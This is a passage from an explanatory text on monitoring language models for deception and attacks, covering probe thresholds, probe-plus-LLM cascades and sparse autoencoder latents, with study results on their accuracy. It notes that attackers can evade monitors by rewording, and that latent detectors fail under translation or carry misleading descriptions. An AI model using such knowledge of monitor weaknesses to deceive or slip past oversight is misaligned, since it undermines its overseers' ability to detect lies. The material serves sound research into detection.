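Because attacks are rare, they set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also combined the probe with a language model. The probe's result is used when its score is very high or very low, and the language model classifies the remaining cases. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Attackers can still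 evade any of these monitors by rewording their requests.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach tries to make single-unit monitoring possible again. If a layer uses superposition to store more features than it has units, a sparse autoencoder may be able to give each feature a new unit of its own, called a latent. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2z + b_2,$$

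where $h$ is the original activation vector, $z$ contains the latents and $\hat h$ is a reconstruction of $h$. There are many more latents than original units, sometimes a million. Training minimises the reconstruction error together with a penalty on active latents, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each latent means from the texts that activate it.

In the earlier two-unit example, a latent that computes ReLU(A − B) would be 1 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer, so an alarm on this one latent would catch every lie without false alarms. But the latent is computed from a weighted sum of the original units, so it is a population monitor of the original network. Training also uses no labels, so the autoencoder learns such a latent only if it helps with reconstruction.

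Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences, so the results are only indirect evidence about deception. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, first from ordinary probes alone and then with latent probes included. Adding latent probes changed the choice for 14 tasks and slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Latent probes also didn't help when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

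Some single latents were excellent detectors on familiar data. One identified mentions of a living room with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, because the latent responded mainly to the English phrase.

The descriptions of latents can also be misleading. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but it was automatically described as responding to the names of researchers and authors. An operator who chose latents by their descriptions would have overlooked it.

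Other researchers have reported better results for latents. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found that latents had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value across all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, latent probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of the datasets tested, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also combine tokens. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that latents beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues object that those ordinary probes used only a single token.

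Latents may be more useful for checking training data. One latent distinguished AI-written text from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to punctuation. This response led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the AI texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe would have revealed the same flaw, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text.
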